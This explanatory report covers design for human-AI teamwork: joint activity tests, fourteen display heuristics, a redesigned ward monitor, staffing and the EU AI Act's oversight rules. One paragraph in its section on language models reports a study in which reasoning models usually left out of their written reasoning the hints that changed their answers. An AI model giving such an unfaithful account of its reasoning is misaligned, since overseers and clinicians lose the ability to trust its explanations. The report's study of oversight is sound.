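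Adding more bad cases would narrow that range but might teach the operators to distrust the software. Recruiting more operators avoids this problem but takes more people off their shifts. Cheaper volunteers may not be good substitutes, since people recruited through online crowdwork gained less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

The test may need to be repeated for each new version of the software. One way to reduce retesting would be to run the new version on all the stored cases and retest people only on those where its output has changed. The method's developers are working on software and a step-by-step guide that would let organisations run simpler tests earlier, while design changes are still affordable.

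No testing budget would be large enough to cover very rare events. If a team completes 300 independent trials without a failure, the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, puts the failure rate below 3/300, or 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even that many trials would not show how the team handles a kind of event that nobody thought to include.

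For this reason, AI Frontiers warns against relying on a patch for each failure a test reveals, because other failures will remain and the patch may introduce new ones. It recommends focusing on whether people can recognise and recover from unexpected failures. An operator who regularly compares the filtered alarms with the raw pressure readings might catch a fault that testers had not anticipated.

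This is a reasonable strategy, but the evidence for it comes largely from the method's developers. They report that every joint activity test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities, which is a good reason to test. However, they do not compare later accidents at organisations that ran such tests with those at organisations that did not.

Short tests may also underestimate complacency, which tends to develop over months of working with a machine that is nearly always right. Operators in a simulator know that someone is watching and that something will probably go wrong. The chemical plant could repeat the test with operators who have used the software for a year. If their success rate in the bad cases had fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, the first test would have overestimated how well they could recover.

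## What the design requires of the machine

The designers would learn from the test at the invented chemical plant that operators notice some problems too late, but they would still have to work out what the software should show instead. Jalaeian and colleagues offer fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, for such decisions, which designers can use to plan a display or review a finished one. Ordinary usability heuristics help make software easy and efficient to operate, and these fourteen add support for work that people and machines do together.

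### The fourteen heuristics

The heuristics support five functions. Event detection is noticing that something has changed, and sensemaking is working out what the change means. Adaptability here means people's ability to adjust what they are doing as conditions change. Perspective-shifting is moving between different views of a situation, and coordination is fitting the partners' actions together.

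| Function | Heuristic | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Event detection | 1. Distinct signals | People can pick out each relevant signal and tell it from the others |
| | 2. Emergent patterns | The data form shapes in which an unusual event looks different from a normal one |
| Sensemaking | 3. Matching complexity | The display shows the relationships that matter, with more context when the situation is uncertain |
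| | 4. Data in context | Each value appears with its history, its expected future and related values |
| Adaptability | 5. Least assertiveness | The machine intrudes no more than the situation requires |
| | 6. Deference | People can take full control and resist the machine's influence when it is wrong |
| | 7. Adjustable involvement | People can take on more or less of the work as quickly as they need to |
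| Perspective-shifting | 8. Big picture and details | People can see both at once, and the display leaves nothing out |
| | 9. Fluid shifts | People can change views without losing their place |
| Coordination | 10. Global explanations | People can learn how the machine generally turns data into outputs, and when it fails |
| | 11. Local explanations | People can see why the machine produced this particular output |
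| | 12. Clear modes | People can see the current mode, what it does and what would change it |
| | 13. Predictability | People can anticipate what the machine will do next |
| | 14. Visible misalignment | People can see that the machine is out of step with the world, even when it cannot detect this itself |

The third heuristic implies that the best style of display depends on the conditions. A number or an icon that appears when needed is quick to read in simple, predictable conditions, but people often do better with graphs that stay on the screen when conditions are complex and uncertain.

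### Signals that people can tell apart

A signal is identifiable if it stands out from the background, and distinguishable if people can tell it from other signals. Before the Überlingen collision, a warning sounded in the Zurich control room and nobody noticed it, so in practice it was not identifiable. If a nurse hears a beep but cannot tell whether it comes from a drug pump or a heart monitor, the two alarms are not distinguishable.

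Both qualities depend on what else is sounding or flashing, so a designer cannot judge an alarm by playing it in a quiet office. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend making signals differ in several ways at once, such as rhythm and timbre (the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin on the same note). Designers can also divide signals between sight and hearing so they compete less. Related signals can share one characteristic and differ in others. All the breathing alarms in an intensive care unit might have the same timbre, with a faster rhythm for the urgent ones. A nurse would then know it was a breathing problem before identifying the specific alarm.

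Even a distinct alarm takes time to deal with. *Metacognitive attention aid for triage of clinical alarms* argues that notifications designed around individual devices can demand too much of nurses' time and effort. Three of the paper's authors had industry affiliations.

### The least assertiveness that will do

Assertiveness is how strongly a machine pushes its output into someone's work. The degrees in the table come from Jalaeian and colleagues, and the ward examples are invented.

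| Degree | What the machine does | On a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows nothing | The nurse looks at the patient |
| Displaying | Shows information without marking any of it as important | A graph of the patient's heart rate |
| Highlighting | Draws attention to what it ranks as important | The graph turns orange where the rate climbs quickly |
| Recommending | Makes a suggestion, filters information or presents an inference | A sepsis score, or a list that omits low-risk patients |
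| Interrupting | Stops the work until someone acknowledges a message | A pop-up that the nurse must close |
| Hard stop | Blocks the work until someone meets a condition | A drug order that will not go through until the doctor enters the patient's allergies |
| Takeover | Acts without any input from the person | A pump that stops the drug by itself |

On the assertiveness scale, all AI systems rank as at least moderately assertive (recommending or above) because they filter information or draw inferences. Even a small grey risk score in the corner of a screen therefore counts as a recommendation. Two displays can have the same level of automation but differ in assertiveness. For example, a pop-up and a panel at the edge of the screen can give a doctor the same advice and leave her the same choice, but only the pop-up interrupts her work.

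Rayo, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Alerts and Dynamically Annotated Visualizations (DAVs)*, compared two designs of this kind. Rayo later co-wrote the heuristics. Twenty physicians ordered imaging tests for 11 simulated patients. Some received pop-up alerts, while others had an annotated display that did not interrupt them. The share of inappropriate orders was 34 per cent with the alerts and 18 per cent with the display. Physicians also preferred the display, especially when the guidance was ambiguous or relied on inaccurate information. The result favours designs that interrupt less, but the two versions also presented the advice differently, so the interruptions may not explain the whole gap.

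Sometimes the least assertive action that will work is for the machine to take control, as when a fighter pilot has lost consciousness. In other cases, the designer has to weigh the harm from people missing a quiet signal against the harm from a forceful signal misleading them.

### Global and local explanations

A global explanation describes how a system works in general, including which data it can use, how it weighs them and when it tends to fail. A local explanation covers a single output. On a ward, a global explanation might be "The model does not use nurses' notes and was trained on few dialysis patients," and a local one might be "The score rose because his breathing rate went from 16 to 24."

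People need global and local explanations at different times. A nurse can study a global explanation in training or on a quiet shift and learn which patients' scores to doubt. A local explanation has to be short enough to read while the patient is waiting. It can be useful even when she agrees with the score, because she may find that the score depends on a measurement she knows to be wrong.

Jalaeian and colleagues suggest showing which data are available to both partners, only to people, only to the machine, or to neither. On a ward, for example, the nurse and the software both have the patient's pulse. Only the nurse can see that he is sweating, and only the software has the figures from thousands of earlier patients. Perhaps neither knows that he took a friend's tablets that morning. Users should also be able to change an input and see how the output changes. A nurse might replace a dialysis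 patient's kidney result with a normal one and find that his risk score drops from 74 to 38.

Explanations have had mixed results in experiments. In the nursing study, adding annotations to a prediction made no significant difference. This may be because a local explanation covers the information the model used, while the best evidence against an output is often information the model didn't use.

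### Showing that the machine is out of step with the world

The fourteenth heuristic sounds impossible to follow. A machine that cannot tell it is wrong cannot warn anyone, and its stated confidence may be as mistaken as its output. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore leave the detection to people and have the display show three comparisons:

- the data the machine used, next to the data available in the world;
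- the goal it is pursuing, next to the goals it might have pursued;
- its picture of the situation, next to the situation itself.

Some marathon runners have resting heart rates so low that they constantly set off hospital alarms. An alarm shown by itself looks like an emergency. If the display also shows the runner's usual resting rate, a nurse can see that the threshold does not suit this patient, even though no software has detected the mistake.

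The second comparison would help a coordinator working with an ambulance agent in a flooded town. Suppose the agent plans routes to minimise total driving time and leaves a badly injured woman until last. The coordinator might think the route was a sensible response to a blocked road. If the screen showed "current goal: least driving time", the coordinator would see that the agent was not prioritising the worst injuries.

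For the third comparison, suppose mud on an autonomous vehicle's sensors makes a clear road appear full of obstacles. A message that the vehicle has stopped for an obstacle would look the same whether or not the obstacle existed. If the supervisor could see the software's obstacle map beside the picture from a clean camera, she would notice that they did not match.

People can make these comparisons only if they have time and some independent information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost none of either. Designers must also know what information the machine lacks. A display can list nurses' notes as a source the model does not use, but not a fact that nobody has recorded.

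### A ward monitor before and after

The following invented example applies the heuristics to a whole design. A monitor at a nurses' station lists 24 patients, each with a risk score from 0 to 100 that the software recalculates every hour. When a score passes 70, the monitor beeps and a pop-up covers the screen until a nurse closes it. The table scores the design on each heuristic from 1 (clearly violates it) to 5 (clearly applies it), the scale practitioners used when they tried out the heuristics.

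| Heuristic | Score | What fails | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distinct signals | 1 | The beep is the same as the drug pumps' | A sound with its own timbre and rhythm |
| 2 and 4. Patterns and context | 2 | A column of numbers hides who is getting worse | A line for each patient showing the last 24 hours |
| 5. Least assertiveness | 1 | Every score above the threshold stops the nurse's work | The row changes colour; the nurse's phone rings only if nobody opens the record within 15 minutes |
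| 8. Big picture and details | 2 | Opening one record hides the other patients | The record opens beside the list |
| 10. Global explanations | 1 | Nurses cannot find out where the model performs badly | A page listing its inputs and the groups of patients it handles poorly |
| 11. Local explanations | 1 | The score appears without reasons | The three measurements that raised it most |
| 12. Clear modes | 1 | The threshold drops to 60 at night without notice | A permanent label with the threshold and when it will change |
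| 13. Predictability | 2 | Nurses do not know when the score will change | The time of the next update |
| 14. Visible misalignment | 1 | The software replaces missing blood results with typical values and hides this | The age of each result, a mark on every substitute value, and a list of relevant facts the model does not use |

The original monitor does better on deference and adjustable involvement, since nurses decide what to do and can assess patients without the score.

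Suppose a man on dialysis has a score of 74. With the first version, the nurse hears a beep, closes the pop-up and sees the number. With the redesign, she sees that a high creatinine level raised the score most, that a substitute value was used for his missing potassium result, and that the model does not take dialysis into account. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, so a high level is expected in this patient. He could still have an infection, so she cannot dismiss the score, but she has reason to examine him and ask for the potassium result before anyone starts treatment.

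The redesign takes up more screen space. If the lines make each row three times as tall, only eight of the 24 patients will fit. Showing the eight with the highest scores would hide anyone whose risk the model had underestimated, and the redesign should reveal that kind of error. A second screen would keep everyone visible, but the nurse would have to look in two places.

It also takes more time. Suppose a nurse needs 3 seconds to read a patient's score and 20 to study the patient's line, reasons and missing data. Studying all 24 patients would take eight minutes, while reading only their scores would take just over one. If she studied six patients and read only the scores of the other 18, she would need about three minutes, but she might choose the wrong six to study.

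The effect on attention is mixed. If the first version produced 30 pop-ups in a shift, and 27 were false alarms that took 20 seconds each, removing them would spare the nurses 27 pointless interruptions and save nine minutes. However, a deteriorating patient might wait 15 minutes before anyone noticed that his row had changed colour. The designers might therefore keep immediate interruptions for very steep rises. The heuristics don't set that threshold, which depends on how quickly patients deteriorate and how often the model is wrong.

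### MITRE's themes and the ten machine requirements

Other researchers had already tried to turn findings about human-machine teams into advice for developers. *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* (McDermott, Walker and colleagues, 2017) came mainly from researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The team screened 76 papers, summarised 39 and sorted the guidance into ten themes. The table gives the closest heuristics for each theme.

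| MITRE theme | What it asks for | Closest heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the machine is doing and how far it has got | 11, 12 |
| Predictability | People can see what it intends to do next | 13 |
| Directing attention | Each partner can point out critical information to the other | 1, 2 |
| Exploring the solution space | Partners can generate several courses of action and compare them | 9, in part |
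| Adaptability | Partners can recognise unexpected situations and have several ways to respond | 7, in part |
| Directability | People can redirect, stop or override the machine | 6, 7 |
| Calibrated trust | People know when to rely on the machine and when to watch it more closely | 10, 14 |
| Common ground | Partners share relevant beliefs, assumptions and intentions, and keep them up to date | 14, in part |
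| Information presentation | People can easily understand the information | 3, 4, 8 |
| Design process | Designers study the work, involve users and test designs in realistic scenarios | None |

Both lists include observability, predictability and directability, as does coactive design. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent lists would be, because the two lists draw on many of the same researchers, and Jalaeian and colleagues cite MITRE's work.

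MITRE's themes have no direct equivalent of the assertiveness scale. The heuristics mostly cover what the machine shows people, but one of MITRE's sample requirements adds that the machine must let people enter information its algorithms had not taken into account. McDermott and colleagues adapt this to a military planning tool, in which a commander can enter how fast troops will move given their casualties and supplies, and the tool then recalculates the fuel they need. On the ward, this requirement would let a nurse enter that a patient is on dialysis, which Hart could not do, and the software would then recalculate or withdraw the patient's score.

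*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) explains how to adapt the general requirements to a particular system. It recommends interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role, typically for 90 minutes. A system used by a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would therefore require at least nine interviews.

The fourteen heuristics developed more directly from ten requirements for machines in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023). Morey, Jalaeian and Rayo worked on both lists. Morey and colleagues called the ten requirements partial and preliminary, and meant them as a first step towards heuristics that designers could use. They thought forty years of research had achieved little on a large scale partly because nobody had translated it well enough for the people who make design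 decisions. MITRE's researchers had made much the same complaint about military systems six years earlier.

### The evidence for the heuristics

The ten requirements came from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners with one to fifteen years of experience in design or human factors then used them to evaluate five designs. Jalaeian and colleagues revised the list and gave it to thirteen other practitioners, who each scored two technologies against every requirement and explained their scores. The researchers used these explanations to revise the list a final time.

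This process shows that practitioners can apply the heuristics, and it probably made the heuristics clearer. But the researchers do not report how closely the practitioners' scores agreed, so two reviewers might judge the same monitor very differently. They also did not test whether higher-scoring designs lead to fewer mistakes, though they call for such tests. A joint activity test could compare the two versions of the ward monitor. If the redesign helped only when the monitor's score was accurate, it would not have achieved the purpose of the fourteenth heuristic.

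### Language models

The heuristics on explanation are especially hard to follow in systems that run on language models, because no written rule links a patient's record to the model's summary of it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that no amount of theoretical training would enable pilots to follow the calculations of complex AI, so the system would need to provide an extra layer of explanation. For a language model, the obvious choice is its own written account of its reasoning.

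A model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, but designers cannot assume so without testing. On a ward, a summary might attribute a warning to the patient's breathing rate when a colleague's speculative note had prompted it, which could lead a nurse to check the breathing rate instead of the note.

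Predictability and clear modes are also difficult, because an agent's behaviour can change between sessions. An agent's assertiveness is easy to underestimate, because even a neutrally worded summary leaves out most of the record and so counts as at least a recommendation.

The fourteenth heuristic may be easier to apply, because the comparisons don't have to rely on the model's description of itself. Conventional software can record which documents the model opened and how old they were, and display this beside the answer. The record cannot show which documents influenced the answer, but it could show a nurse that the model had not opened the latest blood results.

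## What the design requires of people and their organisations

A warning that a language model has not opened the latest blood results helps a nurse only if she has time to read it, understands what it implies and is allowed to act on it. These conditions depend partly on her and partly on her employer.

### What people owe the joint activity

The Basic Compact applies to the human partners too. People who work with a machine should know where it fails, tell it or its operators about changes it cannot detect, check its work at agreed points, and say when they stop monitoring it.

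*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) examines what these duties would involve in an airport control tower. It studies the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for single-runway airports. ISA calculates the order in which aircraft should land and take off, and numbers their electronic strips, the labels controllers use to track them. If an arriving aircraft speeds up, ISA may move it ahead of a departure and renumber the strips.

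If a flying school begins training flights without announcing them, the new aircraft appear on radar but have no strips, so ISA leaves them out of its sequence. The controller has to create the strips by hand, and until then ISA's sequence underestimates the runway traffic. Kirwan and colleagues recommended a function that would automatically fit hand-made strips into the sequence.

If the connection between ISA and the controller's screen fails, the old numbers stay on the strips. Even when the connection works, a controller can miss a change, as some participants in an early trial did when arrows marked a new sequence. A check at an agreed point, such as just before clearing an aircraft for take-off, would catch some of these errors and is more realistic than asking controllers to watch the numbers constantly.

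A controller who takes over in the middle of a change must understand the sequence immediately, so Kirwan and colleagues recommended adding a short briefing on ISA to the handover checklist. The outgoing controller might say that she has overruled ISA on the second departure and that two training aircraft are missing from its sequence. A controller who turns away to take a phone call should likewise tell a colleague that nobody is watching.

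*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) criticises standard models of automation for considering only one person and one machine. In the field studies it cites, members of human teams stay aware of each other's work and take on each other's roles when necessary. An employer who replaces a team member with software may lose this informal cover without noticing, because job descriptions don't mention it.

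### What the employer must supply

Each of these duties requires something that an individual cannot provide.

| What people should do | What the employer must supply |
|---|---|
| Know where the machine fails | Training on its weak cases, repeated when a new version changes them |
| Report changes that it cannot detect | A quick way to enter them, or someone to call |
| Check at agreed points | Enough staff, and time in the schedule |
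| Refuse a wrong output | The authority to refuse, and protection afterwards |
| Say when they stop monitoring | A colleague who can take over |
| Work without the machine when it fails | Regular practice |

Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, had to disobey the charge nurse to do so. A hospital could instead allow anyone at the bedside to pause a treatment triggered by an alert until a doctor examines the patient. Such rules matter because AI can unsettle existing roles. For *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 nurses in Shanghai who used AI tools every day. The nurses said that the boundaries of their roles had blurred and that they needed critical thinking to judge the machine's output.

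Employers also need to hear about mistakes that people catch in time. Hart's refusal would not appear in a system that recorded only injuries. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA and NASA set up, encourages pilots to report their own mistakes by protecting them from prosecution, with a few exceptions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests that such systems will need new categories for errors that arise between people and AI.

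An incident report would be more useful if it recorded the software version, what the screen showed, what information the person and the AI system each lacked, and how someone discovered the problem. A category such as "Nurse ignored alert" leaves out what the nurse knew. AI systems may also report deviations automatically, so employers and regulators would have to decide whether a pilot keeps immunity when the software reports the mistake first.

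### Crew resource management

Aviation already trains people to work as a team. Crew resource management teaches flight crews to use all the people and information available to them, and has them practise leadership, decision-making and communication. It grew out of a 1977 runway collision in Tenerife, the world's worst civil aviation disaster, and the 1978 crash of United Airlines Flight 173. Communication and teamwork had failed in both. The training is now also used on ships' bridges and, in a European version called Team Resource Management, in air traffic control.

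*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* warns that AI partners could disrupt this teamwork, although they might also provide backup in an emergency. It suggests special training in leading a human-AI team. The table shows how some of the skills might carry over.

| Skill | With a human colleague | With an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring each other | Notice that the captain is tired or has missed a call | Compare the output with a source that the AI did not use |
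| Speaking up | Challenge the captain's decision | Correct the input or override the output, then check that the plan has changed |
| Closing the loop | Listen to the colleague repeat the instruction | Check the values that the AI has entered, not just its spoken reply |
| Providing backup | Take over the radio | Take over the AI's tasks if it stops |
| Leading | Decide who flies and who diagnoses the fault | Decide which tasks the AI keeps and who will watch it |

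The paper recommends realistic simulations in which crews see the AI work normally, fail and become unavailable. Crews that have only seen it succeed may first see it fail in flight, when their workload suddenly rises and the AI cannot explain what it was doing.

These recommendations come from a review of human factors research, not from an experiment on training. Success with human crews does not show that the same exercises would reduce overreliance on AI. A general warning to be careful may achieve little, since nurses in the joint activity test followed misleading predictions even though they did not appear to lack effort. Training would probably have to help them recognise when the machine is likely to be wrong.

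A good trial would randomly assign some staff to the training and measure reliance on both right and wrong outputs. Suppose training makes people more sceptical in the earlier example, where the machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 98% (882 cases) | 94% (846 cases) |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 10% (10 cases) | 30% (30 cases) |
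| Right answers in total | 892 | 876 |

People now correct 20 more wrong outputs, but they also reject 36 more right ones. The training would therefore reduce harm only if a missed machine error did more than 1.8 times as much damage as a needless rejection. A study that counted only corrected errors would report a threefold improvement and omit the added rejections.

### Loss of skill

People also need practice without the machine if using it erodes their skills. Researchers can test whether it does in colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, with or without software that marks possible growths on the screen. They often measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

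Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software in late 2021 (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

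Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised and speculated that overreliance was partly to blame. Zhou mentions a possible mechanism from an earlier study, in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on.

An observational before-and-after comparison cannot establish what caused the drop, because anything else that changed at the same time might explain it. *Augmentation or erosion* lists general trends over time, the season and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect detection. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were assigned at random to examination without AI. If doctors had saved the software for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, they would have found fewer in the patients examined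 without it.

Men made up 38 per cent of the earlier patients and 45 per cent of the later ones. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so the detection rate should have risen slightly, yet it fell. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27 per cent lower after the software arrived, and 31 per cent lower after adjusting for sex, age and other factors. But researchers can adjust only for what they recorded, and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

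*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
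|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Their later rate of 36.3 per cent suggests they kept some of the benefit, but three of them, who all started with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. After adjustment, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant lasting gain or loss in either group.

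This result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also used different software and measures. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, likewise describes a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy.

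Experts who responded to the Polish study called for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. Such practice puts patients at risk. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. At those rates, doctors would miss adenomas in about eight more patients for every 100 examinations they did without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this gap may partly exist because doctors who have used AI do worse without it, but Zhou considers that hard to support without examining how each trial worked. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid the risk, but doctors would not practise handling the camera.

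### The staffing problem

An employer that buys AI to reduce staffing may leave the remaining staff without enough time to oversee it. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* that people who distrust an AI system may have to check what it is doing on top of their own task.

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a voice system that phoned 1,431 patients to prepare them for medical procedures. A registered nurse reviewed and signed off on every call. The system's evaluators estimated that preparation took 8.9 minutes of a nurse's time per patient, compared with about 20 by the usual method.

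An invented clinic with similar figures makes 120 calls a day. A nurse takes 20 minutes to make a call, or 9 minutes to review one made by the software. Each nurse has eight hours for this work.

| Arrangement | Time available per call | Time needed per call |
|---|---|---|
| Five nurses, no AI | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Three nurses with AI | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Two nurses with AI | 8 minutes | 9 minutes |
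| One nurse with AI | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |

If the manager keeps only one nurse, the nurse can review 53 calls properly or skim all 120. Suppose she skims them, and a patient goes into surgery without anyone noticing that he told the software he takes a blood thinner. The record will show that she approved the call, so she will be blamed, even though the clinic's decision to save four salaries left her no time to check it properly.

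Total workload may still fall, as it does in this example. Proper review takes 18 hours a day instead of 40, so the clinic could move two nurses to other work and leave the remaining three with spare time for difficult calls. The nurses in Shanghai also said that AI had relieved them of repetitive tasks. The staffing problem arises when managers count the time the software saves but not the time needed to oversee it.

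Time savings are hard to establish. The 8.9 minutes came from the times at which nurses signed reports, excluding gaps of 40 minutes or more. The 20 minutes was the nurses' own estimate, and the study had no comparison group working in the usual way at the same time. In another trial in the review, an AI system interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and consultations took 3.14 minutes instead of 4.41. But patients spent 3.51 minutes with the system, and clinicians had to read its reports. If reading a report took a specialist more than about 76 seconds outside the consultation, the specialist would save no time. The review concludes that the evidence does not establish a reduction in total nursing workload.

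Staffing for an average day also leaves little cover when something goes wrong. If the clinic's software stopped for a day, its three remaining nurses could make only 72 of the 120 calls themselves. The manager would need a plan to postpone the other 48 or bring in more staff.

### Who answers for mistakes

The nursing review covers 28 reports, most of them published in 2026. Four of the systems described were in use or being assessed prospectively with patients, and in all four, nurses or doctors kept authority over clinical decisions. The review found no study of who is accountable after an AI error or how an injured patient can seek redress.

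The review points out that formal authority does not guarantee control. In one trial it covers, patients at an outpatient reception talked mainly to a chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software detected uncertainty. The software missed six of the 40 responses that researchers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. A nurse who waited for a flag would have had no reason to check those six.

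The International Council of Nurses holds nurses personally accountable for their practice, so a nurse cannot simply blame the software for an error. But it would be unfair to hold her responsible for an error that the hospital's procedure prevented her from seeing. Employers could record, for each task they give to an AI system, who may start and stop it, who reviews its output, what that person can see, and who answers for errors that the reviewer could not have caught.

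### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
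- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

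The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor each system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents. Before introducing such a system at work, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives.

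These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. The law firm CMS reports the same date, and gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. AI in a power company's control room may therefore come under the rules eight months before AI in a hospital ward's medical devices.

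The two articles leave much of the interaction between people and machines unspecified.

| What the law requires | What it does not specify |
|---|---|
| People can override the system | How many seconds they need to notice a problem and respond |
| They are aware of automation bias | How often they must catch wrong outputs |
| They have the necessary support | How many outputs one person may review |
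| They can interpret the output | How they can tell the system what it does not know |
| They can stop the system safely | What to do when stopping is itself dangerous, as in a moving ambulance |
| A competent person has the task | How that person hands it over or says that they have stopped monitoring |

A law that covers both hospitals and power stations cannot sensibly set how many minutes a review must take. The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could still give regulators grounds to object to an impossible workload. However, Article 26 preserves employers' freedom to organise their own resources when they carry out oversight measures.

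Employers often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight, according to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At the invented clinic, the chart would show a trained nurse with authority to reject any call, but not that she had four minutes for a review that takes nine. A regulator could learn more by asking how many calls each nurse reviews, how long a proper review takes, and how many deliberately inserted errors the nurses catch on an ordinary shift.
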